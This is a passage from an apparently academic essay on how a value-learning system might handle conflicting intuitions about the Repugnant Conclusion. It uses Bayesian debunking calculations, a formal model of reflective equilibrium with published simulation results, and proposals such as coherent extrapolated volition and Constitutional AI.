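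Nebel then argues from Sally's case back to populations. To keep the numbers small, he supposes that a certain drab life is better for a person than a one-in-three chance of a wonderful life, although he considers one in three unrealistically high. He compares a world in which only Ann exists and has a wonderful life with a world in which Bob, Cat and Dan have drab ones. Ann's world would be just as good if the wonderful life went to Bob, Cat or Dan instead, or if a fair lottery decided which of those three got it. But each of the three would be better off with a guaranteed drab life than with a one-in-three chance of the wonderful one, so the drab world is better than the lottery for everyone who might exist in either. If what is better for everyone is better overall, then three certain drab lives are better than one certain wonderful life.

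The same steps work for any number of people. If a drab life is better than a chance p of a wonderful one, then k wonderful lives are worse than k/p drab ones. For a billion wonderful lives and a chance of 1 in 200, that is 200 billion drab lives, the population of World 4. This argument for the Repugnant Conclusion does not rely on the addition or equality judgments about populations, so someone who gives those up still has to answer it.

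Nebel's case keeps three features of the original puzzle: lives barely worth living, a comparison between living and never existing, and an extreme quantity, which is now a tiny probability instead of a huge population. It removes the crowd, and with it any conflict between people who would gain and people who would lose. A number sceptic will say that the repugnance disappeared with the crowd, as we should expect if the crowd caused the mistake. But the question has also changed, from how good a world is to how good a prospect is for Sally. Many people think it can't be worse for someone never to have existed, and that view alone would leave them unsure what to say about her. Nebel regards the difference in repugnance as hard to explain.

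The case also raises a problem for Parfit's defense of the quality judgment. Parfit held that losing one of the best things in life makes a change bad even if the change brings great net benefits to the people it affects. The matching view for a single person is that any loss in her chance of enjoying the best things makes a prospect worse for her. Sally's parents would then have to choose near-certain discomfort for her to preserve a one-in-a-googolplex chance of the best things, which Nebel calls absurd. A defender has to explain why the best things take absolute priority in judging a world but not in choosing for a child.

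### Where this leaves the quality judgment

Three of the suspected distortions bear on more than one of the four judgments, and it is worth checking which way they push.

| Suspected distortion | Quality judgment | Addition judgment | Equality judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the world one would rather live in | Supports it | Opposes it | Depends on whose life one imagines |
| Undercounting large populations | Supports it | No effect | Opposes it |
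| Picturing drab lives as too bleak | Supports it | Opposes it | No effect |

In the equality judgment, 199 billion people each gain a little and a billion each lose a lot, so anyone who underestimates large numbers of people will undervalue the gains. If her sense of number grew with the square root of the actual number, 199 times as many people would feel like about 14 times as many, far too few to make up for losses 99 times as large. Picturing drab lives too bleakly doesn't affect this comparison, because it depends only on differences between levels, not on where zero is.

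A person who holds the addition and equality judgments therefore does so either despite these distortions or because she accepts a general principle and never tried to picture the crowd. Either way, the quality judgment is the most suspect, although this comparison covers only the distortions that its critics have proposed. Someone who distrusts the addition judgment could reply that a series of small improvements makes people overlook the final outcome.

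None of this shows that the quality judgment is false. Tännsjö, who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion, points out that discrediting the intuition against it doesn't create an intuition in its favour. Anyone who thinks World 4 is better probably inferred this from a theory such as the total view, so their opinion isn't independent evidence for that theory. A learner that disregards the quality judgment has only the other three judgments and transitivity as reasons to rank World 4 above World 1.

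How much the learner should discount the quality judgment is also unclear. Broome's argument would give an intuition about 200 billion people no weight. Pummer concludes only that intuitions of this type provide some reason for belief, and leaves open how strong that reason is compared with opposing ones. The psychological studies measured donations, risk perception and reactions to victims, not how often people are wrong about the value of a drab life.

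## How doubt about an intuition changes what the learner infers

A learner that distrusts the quality judgment still has to decide how much to discount it, and that discount affects how much the learner should trust the other three judgments. In *A Bayesian Analysis of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, Yeo proposes treating an intuition as a kind of test result, which would let the learner calculate both amounts.

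A medical test has a true-positive rate, the share of sick patients who test positive, and a false-positive rate, the share of healthy patients who do. For an intuition that a claim is true, the two rates are how likely a person is to have the intuition if the claim is true and if it is false. In Yeo's example, someone starts out 50% confident in a moral claim and takes the rates to be 90% and 10%, so having the intuition should make her 90% confident. If she learns that she would have had it half the time even if the claim were false, her confidence should fall to 64%. If she learns instead that she had only a 50% chance of having it if the claim were true, her confidence should fall only to 83%.

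On this account, a debunking argument lowers confidence in an intuition, but not necessarily to 50%. The size of the drop also depends on how much weight the intuition had before. If a learner already rates a judgment as 60% reliable because of what it knows about how people judge large numbers, it should not lower that figure again when someone explains number scepticism.

### Calculating which judgment is false

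Suppose transitivity holds, exactly one of the four judgments is false, and each is equally likely beforehand to be the false one. Suppose also that a mistake about one claim doesn't make a mistake about another more likely. Let r₁ be the probability that the person judges the first claim correctly, whether it is true or false, and define r₂, r₃ and r₄ the same way for the other claims.

She has accepted all four claims. If the first is the false one, she made one mistake and got three right, which has probability

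(1 − r₁) × r₂ × r₃ × r₄ = [(1 − r₁) / r₁] × (r₁ × r₂ × r₃ × r₄).

The last bracket and the equal starting probabilities are the same whichever claim is false, so they cancel when we compare the four possibilities. The probability that judgment i is the false one is therefore proportional to (1 − rᵢ) / rᵢ. To get the probability itself, we divide this ratio by the sum of all four ratios.

A reliability of 0.9 gives a ratio of 1/9, and a reliability of 0.6 gives 2/3. The table shows three cases and, for each judgment, the world that would be best or tied for best if that judgment were the false one.

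| Judgment | Best world if it is false | All at 0.9 | Quality at 0.6 | Quality and equality at 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | World 1 | 25% | 11% | 7% |
| Equality | World 2 | 25% | 11% | 43% |
| Dominance | World 3 | 25% | 11% | 7% |
| Quality | World 4 | 25% | 67% | 43% |

In the first case, the conflict alone reduces the learner's confidence in each judgment from 90% to 75%. Lowering the reliability of the quality judgment then raises the learner's confidence in each of the others to 89%, although the learner has found out nothing new about them. Dominance probably deserves more trust than it has in the table, but ruling out a mistake in it only raises the 67% to 75% and the 43% to 46%.

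Even if the quality judgment is no better than a coin toss, so that its ratio is 1, the probability that it is false is only 75%. There is still a 25% chance that one of the other three judgments is the mistake.

The third case changes the learner's choice. If the ranking has no gaps, World 4 is better than World 1 exactly when the quality judgment is false. The probability of that is 67% in the second case and 43% in the third, so a learner that picks the world more likely to be better switches from World 4 to World 1. The quality judgment has the same reliability in both cases, but in the third the learner applies the same doubt to the equality judgment, which also compares worlds of 200 billion people. The switch happens once the reliability of the equality judgment falls below about 0.69.

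This is the difficulty with selective debunking, in which someone directs a debunking argument at some moral judgments but not others. The same doubt may bear on judgments on both sides of a conflict, in which case the result depends on how widely that person applies it. Yeo mentions Tristram McPherson's proposal to settle conflicts of intuition by comparing the best debunking argument against each side. A learner can use the formula to make that comparison numerically, but it first has to work out which judgments each argument applies to.

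### Which judgments depend on grasping the numbers

Number sceptics can accept some claims about billions of people. Pummer notes that they can agree that 7 billion mild hangnail pains are worse than 100,000, because this follows from the principle that more pains are worse, other things equal. The dominance judgment avoids their objection for a similar reason, since people can see that World 4 is better than World 3 without an intuitive grasp of 200 billion.

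The addition judgment also follows from a principle that doesn't depend on population size, so a person is more likely to get it wrong by picturing the lives at level 1 as bleaker than they are.

The equality and quality judgments are more open to doubt, because both weigh something large for each of a few people against something small for each of very many. But she can reach the equality judgment without imagining more than 200 people. World 2 can be divided into a billion groups, each with one person at level 101 and 199 people at level 1. If she thinks it at least as good to bring everyone in a group to level 2, whatever is happening in the other groups, then she can get from World 2 to World 3 by changing one group at a time, without any step she thinks makes things worse.

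This route relies on a principle that Spears and Budolfson call same-number independence in *Repugnant conclusions* (2021). It says that when two populations are the same size, people whom the choice doesn't affect make no difference to the comparison. Economists find the principle attractive because otherwise they would need to know how well off people are in distant places and times to assess a tax. The quality judgment has no equally good route. Replacing one person at 100 with 200 people at 3 changes the population's size, so she would have to ignore unaffected people even when the sizes differ, which the average view doesn't allow. If the learner therefore raises the equality judgment's reliability from 0.6 to 0.8, the quality judgment is again the most likely to be wrong, at 59%.

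The learner's inference also depends on the kind of difficulty people have with large numbers. In Broome's version of number scepticism, such numbers are beyond people's intuition, which suggests that their answers could err in either direction, as in the third case. In Huemer's version, people underestimate large numbers, which makes them more likely to accept the quality judgment and less likely to accept the equality judgment. If someone accepts the equality judgment despite this bias, that is stronger evidence for it than if they had no such bias.

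Suppose undercounting reduces her chance of accepting the equality claim from 90% to 50% if it is true, and from 10% to 2% if it is false. When the two rates differ, we replace (1 − r) / r with the false-positive rate divided by the true-positive rate, which here is 0.04. If r for the quality judgment is still 0.6, the probability that the quality judgment is the false one rises to 72%, and the probability that the equality judgment is the false one drops to 4%. So Huemer can answer the charge of selectivity better than Broome can, provided that people do undercount.

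Some people may grasp large numbers better than others. In *Estimating Large Numbers* (2013), about half of the American adults tested placed numbers between a million and a trillion on a line in proportion to their size, while nearly all the others put a million much too high. A learner could give someone this task before deciding how much to discount their judgments. But a person who places 200 billion correctly may still not give 200 billion lives their proper weight.

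### Shared errors and multiple mistakes

If one weakness affects both the quality and the equality judgment, mistakes about them will tend to occur together. With reliabilities of 0.6 and independent errors, she would get both wrong 16% of the time. If the shared weakness raises this to 30% while the reliabilities stay the same, the chance that she gets only the quality claim wrong falls from 24% to 10%, and the chance that she gets both right rises from 36% to 50%.

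If exactly one of the four judgments is false, this correlation lowers the probability that it is the quality judgment from 43% to 32%. The shared weakness usually produces two mistakes or none, and two are ruled out here, so the probability that the false judgment is addition or dominance rises.

The theorem, however, proves only that *at least* one of the four is false. To allow for several mistakes, the learner can treat each judgment as true with probability r and then exclude the combination in which all four are true. With independent errors, the probability that the quality judgment is false is then 0.4 / (1 − 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9), or 56%. With the shared weakness, it is 67%. (A ranking without gaps also excludes the combination in which all four are false, but this doesn't change the rounded figures.)

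| Probability that the quality judgment is false | Independent errors | Shared weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly one judgment is false | 43% | 32% |
| At least one judgment is false | 56% | 67% |

The learner would choose World 1 under the assumptions in the first row and World 4 under those in the second, even though each judgment's reliability is the same in both. The assumption that she made only one mistake preserves as many of her judgments as possible, but the proof gives no reason to believe it.

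Debunking explanations can overlap too. Yeo agrees with Elizabeth O'Neill that once we know how reliable the immediate causes of a belief are, information about their more distant origins adds nothing. Broome, for example, traces the weakness of intuition to limited experience. If a learner has already measured how badly someone undercounts crowds, lowering its estimate of her reliability again because of where the habit came from would count the same error twice.

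### Estimating reliability without known answers

The figures of 0.9 and 0.6 are only examples. A doctor can measure a test's reliability by trying it on patients whose condition is already known, but there are no population comparisons whose correct answers are already known. Because behaviour alone can't separate values from errors, anyone who sets these reliabilities adds a normative assumption. Yeo recommends trying a range of reliabilities. If the other judgments stay at 0.9, raising the reliability of the quality judgment from 0.5 to 0.9 lowers the probability that it is wrong from 75% to 25%.

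Vavova argues in *The Limits of Rational Belief Revision* that we can't discover that we are probably mistaken about a subject without holding some view about it. She is criticizing the argument that our moral beliefs are probably mistaken because evolution favoured beliefs that help us survive, whether or not they are true. To know that such beliefs are often false, we need some idea of which moral claims are true. We could use the assumption that pain is bad, for example, to check and correct our other moral beliefs, but if we may assume nothing about morality, we can't tell whether the beliefs that help us survive are true.

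Even recognizing that a random method is unreliable requires some knowledge of the subject. Vavova considers someone who tries to find out who the nineteenth US president was by picking a name from a hat containing all the presidents. She should expect to be wrong, but only because she already knows something about presidents, namely that her draw has no connection with who held office when.

Similarly, someone who says the quality judgment is an error because it ignores the size of World 4 is assuming that size matters, which is the question in dispute. Huemer claims more cautiously that we would be insensitive to the size of World 4 whether or not it mattered. This avoids the assumption, but at most it shows that the quality judgment is no more informative than a coin toss. Treating the judgment as evidence *for* World 4 would require knowing that people are wrong about such cases more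 often than right, and so knowing the right answer in some of them.

Someone who debunks only one of her judgments can use the rest to check it, an option the evolutionary sceptic rules out. But here, two of the other three judgments are also disputed. Only dominance is reasonably safe, and by itself it implies nothing about Worlds 1 and 4.

Kumar and May (2019) argue in *How to Debunk Moral Beliefs* that sweeping debunking arguments face a different dilemma. Either the suspicious influence isn't a main basis for the beliefs, or it doesn't make them unjustified. A narrower argument against the quality judgment can run into the same problem. If someone still prefers 4 splendid lives to 800 drab ones, a poor grasp of billions is probably not the main basis of her judgment. She might instead be moved by concern for how good each life is, which someone who rejects the total view won't regard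 as a defect.

Yeo, in *The Scope and Limits of Debunking Arguments in Ethics*, thinks that debunking can work in principle but finds the evidence for some evolutionary versions too weak, because we can't easily observe or vary the causes. Experiments are more promising. For example, they have shown that people give low probabilities too much weight when making decisions. If we read the four worlds as one person's prospects, this bias would make World 1's 1 in 200 chance of a splendid life look better than it is. It doesn't directly affect the original comparison, which involves no chances.

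### If every ranking has repugnant implications

Spears and Budolfson offer a reason to discount the quality judgment that doesn't depend on how people form it. In their view, the usual definition of the Repugnant Conclusion leaves out cases that are just as repugnant. It covers only choices between a small happy population and a large drab one where nobody else exists, but any real choice leaves some people unaffected, at least those who have already died.

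Suppose that 100 billion people live at level 1, whatever we do, and we can add either the people of World 1 (a billion at level 100) or the people of World 4 (200 billion at level 3). Adding the people of World 1 brings the average to 1.98, and adding the people of World 4 brings it to 2.33. The average view therefore favours adding the people of World 4, although it prefers World 1 to World 4 when nobody else exists.

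Spears and Budolfson prove a much more general result about what they call the very repugnant conclusion, in which the larger population also includes many people with terrible lives. Their main assumption, Aggregation, is roughly that a fixed group of people makes hardly any difference to the value of a population once enough others all live at the same level. They also assume that the ranking is complete and transitive, that it doesn't matter who has which life, and, in one version, that a larger population at a higher positive level is better than a smaller one at a lower level, if everyone within each is equally well off. With numbers filled in, that version of the proof has four steps:

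1. Take an unaffected population at level 1, so large that adding a billion splendid lives gives a world worse than one with the same number of people all at 1.3.
2. Instead of the splendid lives, add any number of terrible lives along with enough lives at level 2 that the result is better than a world with the same number of people all at 1.7.
3. If the second world is also the larger one, everyone at 1.7 there is better than everyone at 1.3 in the first.
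4. By transitivity, adding the terrible and drab lives is better than adding the splendid ones.

The result covers the total view, the average view and the variable-value views, which behave like the total view for small populations and like the average view for large ones. It does not cover a few others, including critical-level views and maximin, which ranks populations by their worst-off member. To cover these, Spears and Budolfson broaden the definition again, so that the gain on the other side may consist of tiny improvements to people who exist anyway, at most one per person. They then show that every ranking they know of in population economics has such implications.

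Spears and Budolfson argue that if the original conclusion is enough to disqualify a theory, then the equivalent with unaffected people should be too, and no plausible theory would survive. They don't claim that any of these conclusions is truly repugnant, only that avoiding repugnance can't help anyone choose between theories. A learner that accepted this argument could give the quality judgment no weight, which leads to the 75% calculated earlier. Spears and Budolfson themselves leave open which ranking to adopt.

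A commenter in the online discussion *Spears and Budolfson repugnant conclusions* points out that the average view still gives the intuitive answer in Parfit's original case. A defender of the average view could add that one bad implication is better than two, but the average view also has bad implications that the total view avoids. In one of Spears and Budolfson's examples, ten people live at level −10 whatever happens, and the choice is between adding ten people at level 9 and adding 10,000 people at level 0.000001. The average view favours adding the 10,000, and the total view favours adding the ten.

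The Center for Reducing Suffering denies that the result covers every plausible view. It argues that minimalist views, on which happiness can't make up for suffering, avoid the very repugnant conclusion and can avoid the repugnant versions of the extended one. It also argues that any versions they do face are less repugnant than those other views face. This may be a good defense of minimalist views, but it doesn't help someone who wants to keep the dominance judgment, because a view that counts only suffering gives up that judgment, as Knutsson's does.

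Other work supports Spears and Budolfson's conclusion. In *What calibrating variable-value population ethics suggests*, Spears and Stefánsson apply two leading variable-value views to plausible figures for how many people live across all of time and how well off they are. Given a very weak condition about adding people with good lives, both views are nearly the same as the total view. In *What Should We Agree on about the Repugnant Conclusion?*, Zuber, Venkatesh and 27 colleagues agree that a minimally adequate theory doesn't have to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. Parfit kept looking for a way to avoid it, but in a late paper that Spears and Budolfson quote, he wrote that "we cannot justifiably reject strong arguments merely by claiming that their conclusions are implausible".

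But the learner can drop the requirement without accepting that World 4 is better than World 1. The learner has her answer about these two worlds with nobody else in existence, and the total and average views disagree about that comparison, so her answer still helps to distinguish between them. The learner could also ask her to imagine 100 billion people at level 1 alongside both worlds. If she now favours the 200 billion, her quality judgment depends on who else exists, which the average view implies but Spears and Budolfson consider irrelevant. If she still prefers the billion splendid lives, neither the average view nor the total view describes what she values.

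## Reflective equilibrium as a procedure for revising the judgments

Debunking needs an estimate of how reliable each judgment is, and nobody can check such estimates against known answers. A learner could instead let the person work out for herself which judgment to give up. Philosophers have a standard method for this. She looks for general principles that fit most of her judgments, corrects the judgments that don't fit, improves the principles, and repeats these steps until nothing needs changing, a state called reflective equilibrium.

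### Judgments, principles and background theories

*Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* (Beisbart and Brun, 2024) traces the idea to logic, where Nelson Goodman proposed it to explain what justifies inferences and the rules for making them. In his account, people give up a rule if it permits an inference they refuse to accept, and give up an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. John Rawls later brought the method into ethics and named it reflective equilibrium.

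Rawls starts from considered judgments, the ones people make when calm, informed and trying to get the answer right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes him as saying that people have such judgments "at all levels of generality", from particular cases to general claims. So if someone thinks that adding happy people is good in general but prefers the smaller of two particular civilisations, both judgments count and neither automatically overrules the other. A principle plays a different role from a judgment. It is a proposed summary of what the person thinks, and she may try it out before she believes it.

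In *narrow* reflective equilibrium, only judgments and principles have to fit together. Norman Daniels argued in 1979 for a *wide* version that also includes background theories, such as theories about human psychology or how societies work. He required these theories to have support that is largely independent of the moral judgments they help to assess. Otherwise a person could choose the theories that suit her.

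In the narrow version, someone who holds all four judgments about the four worlds might try the total view, notice that it fits every judgment except quality, and decide whether to give up that judgment or the view. In the wide version, she would also consider how badly people imagine large populations, or whether people unaffected by a choice should influence it.

### A procedure that a computer can run

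This description doesn't specify, among other things, how well a principle has to fit the judgments or when to give up a judgment rather than the principle. Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) built a formal model that specifies these details in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*.

The model uses a fixed list of sentences about some topic, along with their negations, and a fixed set of valid arguments that connect them. The person's initial commitments are the sentences she accepts at the start. She can't accept both a sentence and its negation, but her commitments may still contradict each other indirectly, through the arguments. A theory is a set of sentences from the same list, and it has to be fully consistent.

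Three measures, each with a maximum of 1, determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

account = 1 − (a / N)²

systematicity = 1 − ((p − 1) / c)²

faithfulness = 1 − (f / N)²

N is the number of sentences, counting a sentence and its negation once.

*Account* measures how well the theory fits the person's current commitments. To get a, we add 1 for every commitment that the theory contradicts or doesn't imply, and 0.3 for every sentence the theory implies on which she has no commitment. *Systematicity* is higher when fewer principles imply more sentences, where p is the number of principles and c is the number of sentences they imply, including themselves. *Faithfulness* measures how many of her initial commitments she has kept, and f is the number she has dropped or reversed. New commitments don't increase f. Because of the squares, each additional mismatch lowers the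 score more than the previous one.

The achievement function combines the three measures. Beisbart and colleagues used these weights in their examples:

achievement = 0.35 × account + 0.55 × systematicity + 0.10 × faithfulness.

The person first adopts the theory that gives the highest achievement with her current commitments, then adopts the commitments that give the highest achievement with that theory. She repeats these two steps until a full round changes neither the theory nor the commitments. If several options tie for best at either step, she keeps her current one if it is among them and otherwise picks one of them at random.

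Beisbart and colleagues prove that the process always stops, because achievement never falls and there are only finitely many combinations of theory and commitments. It may stop short of the best combination, since each step changes only the theory or only the commitments. They call a state a *full* equilibrium only if it has the highest achievement possible from that starting point and its commitments are exactly what the theory implies. In 500 runs from random starting points on a small example with seven sentences, 95% of the end states had the highest possible achievement, and 75% of those were full equilibria.

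### Running it on the four judgments

Suppose the list contains six sentences: the four judgments, "the total view is correct" and "the average view is correct". The total view implies the addition, equality and dominance judgments, and the negation of the quality judgment. The average view implies equality, dominance and quality, and the negation of addition. Each view implies that the other is wrong. Addition, equality and dominance together imply the negation of quality, by a further argument that relies on transitivity. The person starts by accepting all four judgments and has no opinion about either view.

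**Choosing a theory.** The total view contradicts one of her commitments, which adds 1 to a, and implies something about each of the two views, which adds 0.3 twice. So a is 1.6 and account is 1 − (1.6/6)², or 0.929. The average view also contradicts one commitment and gets the same score. Each view is a single principle, so systematicity is 1 for both. The model allows other theories, such as a list of three of her judgments, but none scores as high with these weights. The two views are tied, so a random draw decides between them.

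**Revising the commitments.** Suppose the draw selects the total view. She accepts it and rejects the average view, which improves account without reducing faithfulness. She then has three options for the quality judgment.

| What she does with the quality judgment | Account | Faithfulness | 0.35 × account + 0.10 × faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 0.972 | 1 | 0.440 |
| Has no opinion | 0.998 | 0.972 | 0.446 |
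| Rejects it | 1 | 0.972 | 0.447 |

She rejects it. In the next round the total view fits her commitments perfectly, so nothing changes and the process stops in a full equilibrium with World 4 ranked highest. If the draw had selected the average view, she would have rejected the addition judgment by the same arithmetic and ended in an equally good full equilibrium with World 1 ranked highest.

So the procedure removes the contradiction, but how it does so depends on chance. Starting with a fifth judgment can break the tie. Suppose she also judges that 4 people at level 100 are at least as good as 800 people at level 3. The average view implies this and the total view contradicts it. With seven sentences on the list, account is 0.948 for the average view and 0.862 for the total view, so she adopts the average view and gives up addition. If her fifth judgment is instead that ten billion people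 at level 99 are better than one person at level 100, which the total view implies and the average view contradicts, the scores are reversed and she gives up quality.

Someone may well hold both of these extra judgments, and then the tie returns. If the learner happens to ask her about only one, its choice of question breaks the tie. The procedure counts commitments, much as Bradley-Terry fitting counts answers, and both have the weakness that their results depend on which questions the learner asks.

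The result also depends on the weights. If account has a weight of 0.20 and faithfulness a weight of 0.25, and the draw selects the total view, keeping the quality judgment scores 0.444 and rejecting it scores 0.443, so she keeps the judgment. The process then stops with her holding both the total view and a judgment that contradicts it.

How she weighs account against systematicity can also change which judgments she gives up. Suppose her fifth judgment is that adding World 1's people is at least as good as adding World 4's, even when 100 billion others live at level 1 either way. This is false on both the total and average views. She can adopt one of those views and give up two judgments, or build a theory from this judgment and any three of the original four and give up only one.

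| Weights for account, systematicity and faithfulness | Score of either view | Score of a list of four judgments | What she gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.55, 0.10 | 0.852 | 0.781 | The new judgment, and either quality or addition |
| 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | 0.803 | 0.827 | One of the original four |

The scores leave out faithfulness, which is the same for every theory at this step. Both sets of weights appear in published simulations. With the second set, which of the original four she loses is random, and she is as likely to lose dominance as quality. Nobody would revise their judgments like that, and Beisbart and colleagues acknowledge that real people hold some commitments more firmly than others. They left this out to keep the model simple, and say it would be easy to add.

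Systematicity has its own weakness, because any theory with a single principle scores 1, however little it implies (Freivogel and Cacean 2024, *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, chapter *Extreme Values for Account, Systematicity, and Faithfulness*). A theory consisting only of "World 4 is better than World 3" therefore scores as high as the total view, although it implies nothing about the other comparisons.

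### What the simulations found

The four judgments are one small case, and they might be unusually prone to ties. Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran the model with weights of 0.55, 0.35 and 0.10 on 13,000 randomly generated sets of arguments, each with seven sentences and two random starting points. Of the 26,000 starting points, 13,621 led to at least one full equilibrium, and 77% of those led to exactly one. Because of ties, each of the other 23% led to more than one.

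Different starting points led to the same result less often. Among the 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to a single full equilibrium, only 27% reached the same one, and with other weights this ranged from 15% to 34%. But the process did bring views closer together. Only 7% of the pairs were compatible at the start, meaning that someone could hold both sets of commitments without contradiction, and 31% were compatible at the end.

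Even one person can supply different starting points, because their answers can vary from session to session, as they did in the kidney study. A learner that started from Monday's answers could therefore reach a different equilibrium from one that started from Thursday's. The 27% figure probably exaggerates this risk, because Freivogel's starting points were random, and more similar starting points tended to lead to more similar results.

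He also tested the objection that this method can support any conclusion. For 30 of the sets of arguments, he tried all 2,186 possible starting points. Typically, about 870 of them led to a full equilibrium, but they led to only 22 different ones. Yet in all 30 cases, every sentence on the list was part of some full equilibrium, and so was its negation. The equilibria reached from a single starting point, however, almost never together included both sides of every question.

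Freivogel and Cacean then simulated 576,000 set-ups, each combining one of four versions of the model (the original and three variants) with a set of arguments, a starting point and a set of weights. Their lists had six to nine sentences. According to the chapter *General Ensemble Properties*, two or more combinations of theory and commitments tied for the highest achievement in 58% of cases. Lowering the weight on faithfulness moved the results further from the starting point and from each other.

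The chapter *Consistency* is most relevant to someone who holds all four judgments. When the initial commitments contradicted each other, the original model ended with consistent commitments only 46% of the time. When they were consistent, it ended with inconsistent ones only 4% of the time. Both figures are averages over 36 sets of weights, many of which heavily favour faithfulness. In the variants without the squares, the process always removed the contradiction if account had more weight than faithfulness, and never did if it had less.

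Freivogel and Cacean conclude that they can't give a general verdict on the model because the results depend so much on the set-up. A designer who wanted to use it for population judgments would have to choose the weights, and couldn't infer them from the person's four judgments.

### Coherence from a bad starting point

Critics of reflective equilibrium have long said that it only makes a person's existing beliefs consistent. Freivogel traces the complaint to Peter Singer's 1974 reply to Rawls. Richard Brandt made a related argument in 1979, that if a person's initial judgments have no credibility of their own, making them fit together doesn't give them any.

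Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath sharpened this objection in 2010. They imagine someone whose considered judgments include the claim that people are sometimes morally required to kill at random. She could follow the method perfectly and end up with principles that fit this judgment, but it would be odd to call her view reasonable. They are willing to assume that each person would reach a single equilibrium, so their objection doesn't depend on the same person being able to reach several.

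In population ethics, someone who mistakenly pictures every life at level 3 as miserable may start out with the quality judgment and a dozen others like it, all based on that mistake. The average view would then fit her commitments very well, and she could not tell from the arithmetic that she had misread the scale.

Defenders can reply by filtering the judgments first, as Rawls did, to exclude those that people make in haste, under pressure or out of self-interest. This would exclude careless judgments, but someone can misjudge drab lives calmly and with plenty of time. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues instead that the method doesn't need a strong filter, because it can remove bad judgments along the way. The formal model only partly supports this. It tends to drop commitments that fit poorly with the rest, so it can correct an isolated mistake, but not one that most of the initial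 commitments share.

Another reply is that equilibrium requires more than coherence, and Baumberger and Brun defend a version of it in *Reflective Equilibrium and Understanding*. Beisbart and colleagues likewise include faithfulness to initial commitments, partly because those commitments may have some credibility of their own. But this assumes the credibility that Brandt denied. Beisbart and colleagues also answer the charge that the method is too conservative by saying that it depends on how much weight faithfulness gets. That is true, but lowering the weight only loosens the tie to the initial commitments and gives the person no direction for revising them.

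Background theories do more to answer the objection because they bring in evidence from elsewhere. Suppose the person learns how poorly people imagine large populations and decides that a mismatch with her quality judgment should count only half as much. In the first example, the total view's mismatch falls from 1.6 to 1.1 and its account rises to 0.966, while the average view's stays at 0.929. This breaks the tie in favor of the total view, so she gives up her quality judgment.

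If she applies the same doubt to the equality judgment, nothing changes, because both views accept that judgment. In the Bayesian calculation, extending the doubt to equality made the learner switch to World 1. The Bayesian method treats every judgment as a possible mistake, whereas in reflective equilibrium she is unlikely to give up a judgment unless some attractive theory denies it. Adding a theory that ranks worlds by their best-off members would put the equality judgment at risk again. So whoever draws up the list of theories has a lot of influence over the result.

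But background theories don't fully answer Kelly and McGrath, because anyone who discounts the quality judgment for ignoring the size of World 4 already assumes that size matters. Daniels asked only that background theories be *largely* independent of the judgments they assess, and complete independence is probably impossible here.

### Twenty-nine experts revise a requirement

For decades, many philosophers held that any adequate theory of population had to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. In 2021, Zuber and colleagues published a statement that an adequate theory doesn't have to avoid it. This is a rare public example of specialists revising a considered judgment together.

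In terms of reflective equilibrium, the signatories demoted the quality judgment without adopting its opposite. Spears (2021), one of the signatories, explains that they agreed for different reasons. Some believe the Repugnant Conclusion is true, some are unsure but wouldn't mind much if it were, and others think it makes no sense. A learner therefore can't count them as 29 votes for World 4 over World 1. Their agreement is at most evidence that people who know the impossibility theorems well can stop treating the quality judgment as fixed.

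In the online discussion under Spears's announcement, several readers questioned even that. One agreed with every claim in the statement but thought it shouldn't have appeared in a journal, because it reads more like a petition than research. Another saw it as an appeal to authority, since it contains little argument and might pressure people who still find the conclusion repugnant. Another objection was that nobody had surveyed the field, so nobody knew whether thirty equally prominent people would have signed the opposite statement.

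Others defended the statement. One commenter pointed out that the field grew largely out of Parfit's search for a theory that avoids the conclusion, so it was useful to learn that leading researchers no longer accept this aim. Another argued that when researchers in a field have failed to respond to good arguments, someone may need to collect and repeat them. Spears replied that the statement is a substantive position in population ethics, not merely a call for a change of focus.

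The statistical objection matters most for a value learner. If the organisers invited people they expected to agree, we can learn little from the number of signatures about how reflection changes experts' judgments in general. Parfit reflected on the problem for longer than almost anyone and never stopped trying to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. It would be more informative to ask many specialists, including those who left the field, for their judgments before and after they first studied the theorems.

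### Who does the reflecting

**The person herself** has the best claim to decide what she values, but she can carry out only a small part of the procedure. Freivogel mentions that one careful application, to a principle about precaution, involved well over a hundred elements. If she can accept, reject or leave open each of a hundred sentences, there are 3¹⁰⁰ possible sets of commitments, so she would have to take small steps and might stop far from the best result. People also leave contradictions in place after noticing them, as the experiment with pairs of equivalent moral cases showed.

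**An idealised version of the person** wouldn't have these limits. In 2004 Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a powerful AI should act on humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*, roughly what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. The AI would act on these wishes where they agree. Paul Christiano's version of *indirect normativity*, from 2012, defines the AI's goal as whatever a particular person would write down after reflecting for a very long time in a simulated environment with enormous computing power. Nobody has to run the simulation, because the AI would reason about its result, as a mathematician reasons about a number too large to write out.

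Both proposals postpone the conflict between the four judgments without settling it. An idealised person still starts with those judgments and can face ties. Yudkowsky's condition of agreement is mainly meant for differences between people, but could also apply to different extrapolations of one person. If half of those extrapolations ended with the total view and half with the average view, they would agree that World 4 is better than World 3 but disagree about Worlds 1 and 4, so the AI would have no instruction for choosing between those two.

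An AI also needs a model of how the person would reflect. It has to distinguish changes of mind that count as learning from those that come from fatigue, flattery or a clever but bad argument. It can't draw that distinction from her present behaviour alone, for the reason Armstrong and Mindermann gave about values and errors. Someone has to add a normative assumption about what good reflection is. Reflective equilibrium could supply one, but using it would mean accepting its weights too.

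A language model could do some of the work with the person or for her. Brophy (2025) argues in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment* that companies already follow something like the wide method when they train such models. They start from messy human judgments, filter them, write down organising principles, test the results and repeat. His main example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to a written list of principles.

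Brophy notes that Constitutional AI uses fixed principles to correct the model's answers, whereas reflective equilibrium requires revising principles to fit judgments as well. Partly because he thinks it would make the process more legitimate, he recommends making the principles revisable. For example, if the principles included the total view, a strong and stable judgment against World 4 should be able to change them.

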